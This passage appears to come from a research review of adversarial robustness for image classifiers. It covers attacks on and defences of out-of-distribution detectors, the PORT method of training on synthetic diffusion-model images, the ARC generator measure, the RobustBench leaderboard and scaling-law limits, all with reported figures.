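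Sehwag and colleagues call their design a first step and say that the main challenge is robustness to all out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. No training set can contain every kind of unfamiliar image, and an attacker can look for a kind that the defender left out.

### Later attacks and defences

The published abstract's claim that the work is "the first analysis" of such systems under attack is true only in a fairly narrow sense, because Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, had already trained networks to keep their confidence low on noise altered to raise that confidence. They also proved that networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, always reach high confidence somewhere far from the training data. The Princeton group added a broad test of existing detectors and defences.

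Four of the group, without Chiang, extended the test to six detectors. Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, attacked the classifier and the detector together by minimising

λ · D(x) + ℓ(x, T)

where D is the detector's measure of how unfamiliar the image x is, and ℓ is the classifier's loss for the target label T. At ε = 8, between 82% and 100% of attacked photographs got past the detector and received the chosen label. Some of these detectors don't use confidence at all, so replacing the confidence score with another measure doesn't solve the problem. There was one partial exception. A detector that compresses and reconstructs each image, and rejects those that come out badly, caught every attacked digit and noise image. But it missed 93.6% of internet photographs that nobody had altered.

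Adversarial training reduced the success rate of these attacks on photographs to between 20% and 53%, but it made most of the detectors that rely on the classifier worse at detecting unfamiliar images that hadn't been altered. ODIN's miss rate for unaltered ImageNet images rose from 24.7% to 72.8%. Attacked ImageNet images got past ODIN less often, 49.2% of the time, presumably because the attack was also designed to produce a particular label.

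Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, added the opposite attack, which alters a familiar image so that the detector rejects it. A car might then ignore a real stop sign. They found a budget of ε = 1 was enough to defeat common detectors. On the German road-sign benchmark used in *DARTS*, altering both familiar and unfamiliar images raised the miss rate of a simple confidence threshold from 1.13% to 97.59%. Their defence, ALOE, trains on altered images of both kinds and reduced the rate to 0.66%. On CIFAR-10, the best version of ALOE still had a miss rate of 41.59%.

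In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein guaranteed an upper limit on a network's confidence for images with no correct label. Their method computes this limit by passing a range of possible values for each pixel through the network, layer by layer, and the limit holds anywhere within the budget. They then trained the network to lower the limit around unfamiliar images, using 50 million of them.

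They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image scores as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. For a classifier of house numbers, the guaranteed AUROC was above 97% against each set of unfamiliar images in their main results, with no loss of accuracy. For CIFAR-10, their recommended version kept its accuracy of 90.1%, but its guaranteed AUROC against images from the similar CIFAR-100 dataset was 42.3%, at a budget of about 2.5 on the 0-to-255 scale.

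In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) attacked several of the early defences with larger changes (ε = 8), and almost all did worse than guessing. When they altered both familiar and unfamiliar images, ALOE with a plain confidence score had an AUROC of 28.7%, while their own method, ATD, reached 69.3%. ATD trains a separate network to tell the two kinds of image apart, using altered real images of both kinds and synthetic unfamiliar examples from a generator.

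Later work has continued to rely on adversarial training. *RODEO* (2025) creates unfamiliar training examples suited to each dataset. On CIFAR-10, it scored 87.4 out of 100 on unaltered images and 70.2 under attack. Without adversarial training, it scored 93.1 on unaltered images and zero under attack. *HALO* (2025) trains a network to resist attacks on both its labels and its OOD detection, and *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines adversarial training with a method for smoothing the loss surface.

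Detectors added to an existing network without retraining it remain much weaker. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) tested ODIN on CIFAR-10 in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, and its AUROC fell to 5.6% when an attack at ε = 8 made unfamiliar images look familiar. Their detector, ROSS, adds random noise to 25 copies of an image and combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary, since scores for unfamiliar images tend to vary more. The best version of ROSS reached an AUROC of 58.8% against an attack on the underlying score. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it missed 82% of the attacked unfamiliar images.

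## Training on synthetic images to resist attack

The 2019 defence added unfamiliar images to a classifier's training set. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2022) instead added millions of synthetic images resembling those already in the set. Their method, PORT, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.1% to 60.6%, and most records set since have also relied on synthetic images.

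### Why more images help

Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training because the network must correctly classify each photograph and every slightly altered version of it. With a small training set, the network learns to resist attacks on the training photographs but does much worse on new ones. In a workshop version of the paper, titled *On Improving Adversarial Robustness Using Proxy Distributions*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) trained a network on up to 2 million synthetic images to tell cars from trucks. With 100,000 images it labelled over 90% of real photographs correctly, but its robust accuracy on them rose much more slowly as images were added.

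Real photographs are expensive to collect and label, so PORT takes its extra images from a generative model trained on the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. These images help even though the generator has no other source of information. The likely reason is that a classifier can memorise 50,000 photographs much more easily than 10 million images, and the generated images include plausible variations that the photographs lack.

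The main results use a diffusion model called DDPM, which starts from random noise and removes it in 250 steps until an image appears. These images come without labels, so the team labelled them with another network, also trained only on the CIFAR-10 photographs, that is 99.0% accurate on the test set. Some labels must be wrong, because networks of similar accuracy disagreed on up to 10% of the synthetic images. Generating a million images took about 24 hours on four graphics cards.

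### How robustness carries over to real images

A classifier that resists attacks on synthetic images might not resist them on real ones. Sehwag and colleagues prove a limit on how much the two can differ. They call the source of the extra images a proxy distribution, meaning an approximation of the real data distribution from which one can draw as many samples as one likes. They define the average robustness of a classifier h on a distribution D as

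Rob(h, D) = the average over (x, y) from D of [ the distance from x to the nearest point that h does not label y ]

The limit depends on the conditional Wasserstein distance between the real and proxy distributions. To find it, one pairs real images with synthetic images of the same class so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. That average is the distance. Theorem 1 says that if each class is equally common in both distributions, then for any classifier h

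| Rob(h, proxy) − Rob(h, real) | ≤ conditional Wasserstein distance

Suppose each image is a single number. Real images of one class are all at −1 and those of the other at +1, while the synthetic images are at −0.8 and +0.8. The classifier's threshold is 0. An attacker must move a real image by 1 to change its label and a synthetic one by 0.8, so the average robustness is 1 on real data and 0.8 on synthetic data. Each real image is 0.2 from its synthetic partner, and the gap in robustness is also 0.2, the largest the theorem allows.

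The proof uses the triangle inequality. An attacker could first turn a real image into its synthetic partner and then change that partner into the nearest misclassified point. The shortest attack on the real image can't be longer than this two-step route, so in the example real images are at most 0.2 more robust than synthetic ones. The same argument works in the other direction.

The pairs must stay within a class because otherwise wrong labels would go unnoticed. If the generator put its images at −1 and +1 but swapped the labels, the two sets of images would look identical, but the conditional distance would be 2 and the classifier would get every synthetic image wrong.

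Sehwag and colleagues also prove that the limit is tight, meaning that for any classifier and any real distribution, some proxy distribution reaches it. But the theorem doesn't cover robust accuracy at a fixed budget, which is what their experiments on images measure. If the attacker in the example has a budget of 0.9, robust accuracy is 100% on the real images and 0% on the synthetic ones, even though they are only 0.2 apart. The theorem also applies to a given classifier, so it doesn't show whether training on synthetic images will produce a robust one.

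### A measure for choosing generators

The conditional Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate from image samples, so the conference paper introduces a substitute, ARC. It is based on how well a second classifier, the discriminator, can tell synthetic images from real ones under attack.

Without an attack, this test is too easy to be useful. An ordinary network told real from synthetic at least 98.3% of the time for all seven generators the team tried. So they let an attacker change each image by up to ε and trained the discriminator to withstand this. As ε grows, the discriminator's accuracy falls towards 50%, which is no better than guessing, and it falls sooner if the two kinds of image are close together. ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line:

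ARC = ∫ (robust discrimination accuracy at ε − ½) dε

If one real and one synthetic image are a distance d apart, the discriminator is always right while ε is below d/2, so the curve is ½ above the 50% line. At d/2 the attacker can move both images to the midpoint, and accuracy drops to 50%. The area is therefore ½ × d/2 = d/4. In the earlier example d is 0.2, which gives an ARC of 0.05.

By Theorem 2, the conditional Wasserstein distance is always at least four times ARC. In the example it is exactly four times ARC, since 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. A high ARC therefore means that the synthetic images are far from the real ones, but Theorem 1 would need a guarantee that they are close, which a low ARC doesn't provide. The discriminator also doesn't use class labels, so the generator with swapped labels would have an ARC of zero.

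The case for ARC is therefore mainly empirical. The team trained a small network, ResNet-18, on a million images from each generator and no real photographs, then measured its robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. They compared the results with two scores for which lower is better, ARC and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID is the usual score for image quality, and it compares statistics of the features that a standard network extracts from real and synthetic images.

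| Training images | Robust accuracy | FID | ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDPM | 53.1% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| 50,000 real photographs | 48.7% | – | – |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 12.61 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 4.61 | 1.55 |

All the generators except DDPM are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to make images that a second network, the discriminator, misclassifies as real. Training on a million DDPM images worked better than training on the 50,000 photographs that DDPM had learned from.

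ARC put all seven generators in the right order, which would happen by chance once in 5,040 tries. FID ranked StyleGAN first and WGAN-ALP last, although WGAN-ALP came third. This is good evidence that ARC measures something relevant that FID does not, but it comes from one dataset, and some of the generators' results are so close (33.7% and 33.4%) that another training run could have reversed them. ARC was less accurate at predicting ordinary accuracy after ordinary training, where it ranked StyleGAN second but StyleGAN came fourth.

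### What PORT achieved

PORT runs adversarial training on both kinds of image and minimises

0.4 · (average adversarial loss on real images) + 0.6 · (average adversarial loss on synthetic images)

The team chose the weight of 0.4 after trying ten values. With 50,000 real images and 10 million synthetic ones, each real image counts about 130 times as much as each synthetic image. Half of the images in every training batch are real, so training takes twice as long as usual, regardless of the number of synthetic images.

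| Test on CIFAR-10 | Network | Baseline | PORT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust accuracy, L∞, ε = 8/255 | WRN-34-10 | 53.1% | 60.6% |
| Robust accuracy, L∞, ε = 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 48.7% | 55.7% |
| Robust accuracy, L2, ε ≈ 0.5 | WRN-34-10 | 73.7% | 77.8% |
| Robust accuracy, L2, ε ≈ 0.5 | ResNet-18 | 67.7% | 74.4% |
| Certified robust accuracy, L2, ε ≈ 0.43 | WRN-28-10 | 58.6% | 66.2% |

ResNet-18 trained with PORT was more robust than a network with 16 times as many parameters trained without synthetic images, which scored 53.4%. PORT also improved accuracy on unaltered images, from 84.9% to 87.0% for WRN-34-10 in the L∞ test. The best earlier result without extra data was 57.2%, from a network almost six times the size of WRN-34-10, so PORT raised the record by 3.4 points. The abstract gives a gain of 7.5 points because it compares networks of the same size.

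The certified figures come from randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the label that the network gives most often. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, no change within a certain L2 distance can alter the result, apart from a small chance of error from the sampling. PORT's 66.2% also beat the 63.8% that the baseline method reached with 500,000 extra real photographs. But the certified figures cover changes of only up to 2/255 per pixel value, compared with 8/255 in the L∞ tests.

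The choice of generator greatly affected robust accuracy. With StyleGAN images, PORT achieved 52.5%, slightly worse than with no synthetic images, although StyleGAN had the best FID. This suggests that the gain from DDPM came from the images rather than another detail of the training.

The team also tried to select the most useful DDPM images by scoring 15 million with a robust discriminator and keeping the 10 million that looked most real. Training on these gave the headline robust accuracy of 60.6%, but 10 million random images gave 60.3%, so nearly all the gain came from having more images. A stricter cut might help more. When the team sorted 6 million images into ten groups by score, robust accuracy differed by up to 4 points between the best and worst groups.

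The abstract reports improvements on five datasets, but the gains vary widely. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, PORT reached 30.5% robust accuracy, compared with 29.3% for the best earlier method in the paper's comparison. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, robust accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, from 28.1% to 28.4%. For ImageNet, the team had 1.2 million real images and generated just 400,000 more, whereas for CIFAR-10 they had 200 synthetic images for every real one. The small gain may be due to a shortage of synthetic images, or to a generator that works less well with a thousand classes.

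The advantage of diffusion models over GANs is also much smaller outside CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, images from a GAN called BigGAN gave 28.2%. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, the GAN images gave 63.1% and the DDPM images gave 63.4%.

### RobustBench

Researchers have broken many defences that had looked strong. Chiang, Mittal and Sehwag helped create a public benchmark that tests every model with the same attacks. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, describes the benchmark. Sehwag was one of its four equal first contributors.

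RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step sizes automatically and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth is a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs. Each attack runs only on images that the model still labels correctly after the earlier attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail.

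The result is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack might fool the model on more images. For one model, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 18.50%, but the Croce team reduced this to 7.40% by restarting the black-box attack 30 times. RobustBench makes such overestimates less likely by excluding models that give attackers no usable gradient, that behave randomly, or that solve an optimisation problem for every input. Such defences often block standard attacks without making the model much more robust.

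The leaderboard lists the version of PORT that was trained on random images, with a score of 60.27%. Three of PORT's authors also worked on the benchmark, but this is little cause for concern because the model is public and AutoAttack needs no tuning, so anyone can repeat the test.

### Later records

In March 2021, Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues at DeepMind also reported that randomly drawn synthetic images improve robustness. Both versions of the Princeton paper on PORT describe this as concurrent work. A later DeepMind paper by Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, also uses generators trained only on the original training set. The Princeton paper's distinctive contributions are the theorems, ARC and the certified results.

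Better diffusion models and more images soon raised the record. In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% on the same CIFAR-10 test, using 50 million synthetic images and a much larger network than PORT's. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 74% with 300 million images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how far this could go. They trained many networks and fitted a formula for the loss,

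loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and B and E depend on the images' FID. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. Even with perfect synthetic images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

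Part of the remaining 10% may be impossible to gain. In a small study, people also disagreed with the original label on about 10% of the images that AutoAttack had altered because, for example, a horse no longer looked like a horse. If that estimate is right, a model could score 100% only by giving some labels that people consider wrong.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 survey of the leaderboard, covers 98 CIFAR-10 models, none newer than 2024. The highest score is 75.28%, for a model called MeanSparse. Bunzel also compared accuracy on unaltered images. MeanSparse labels 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, and the robust models on the list are on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

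Later researchers adopted synthetic images but generally not ARC. Bartoldson and colleagues cite the Princeton paper for its use of synthetic data but measure image quality by FID, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes FID as the usual measure. This is probably partly because ARC requires training a new robust discriminator for every generator and every value of ε. FID may also work better for the comparisons researchers now make. Five of the seven image sources in the scaling study are the same diffusion model run for different numbers of steps, and these are easier to compare than a diffusion model and six GANs.

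It is still unclear how much image quality matters. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, suggest that quality may not be the main reason synthetic images help. They found that networks trained with these images needed fewer internal dimensions to classify photographs, which they connect with earlier evidence that synthetic images are easier to classify than real ones. They also trained the classifier to form internal representations similar to the diffusion model's. With 50 million synthetic images, this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.31% to 72.03%.

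The same study provides a better test of synthetic data on ImageNet than PORT's 0.3-point result. With 4 million synthetic images and photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 rose from 49.4% to 54.3% for one network and from 51.6% to 54.9% for another, before the diffusion model was used as a teacher. Unlike PORT's networks, both had already learned general visual features from other data.
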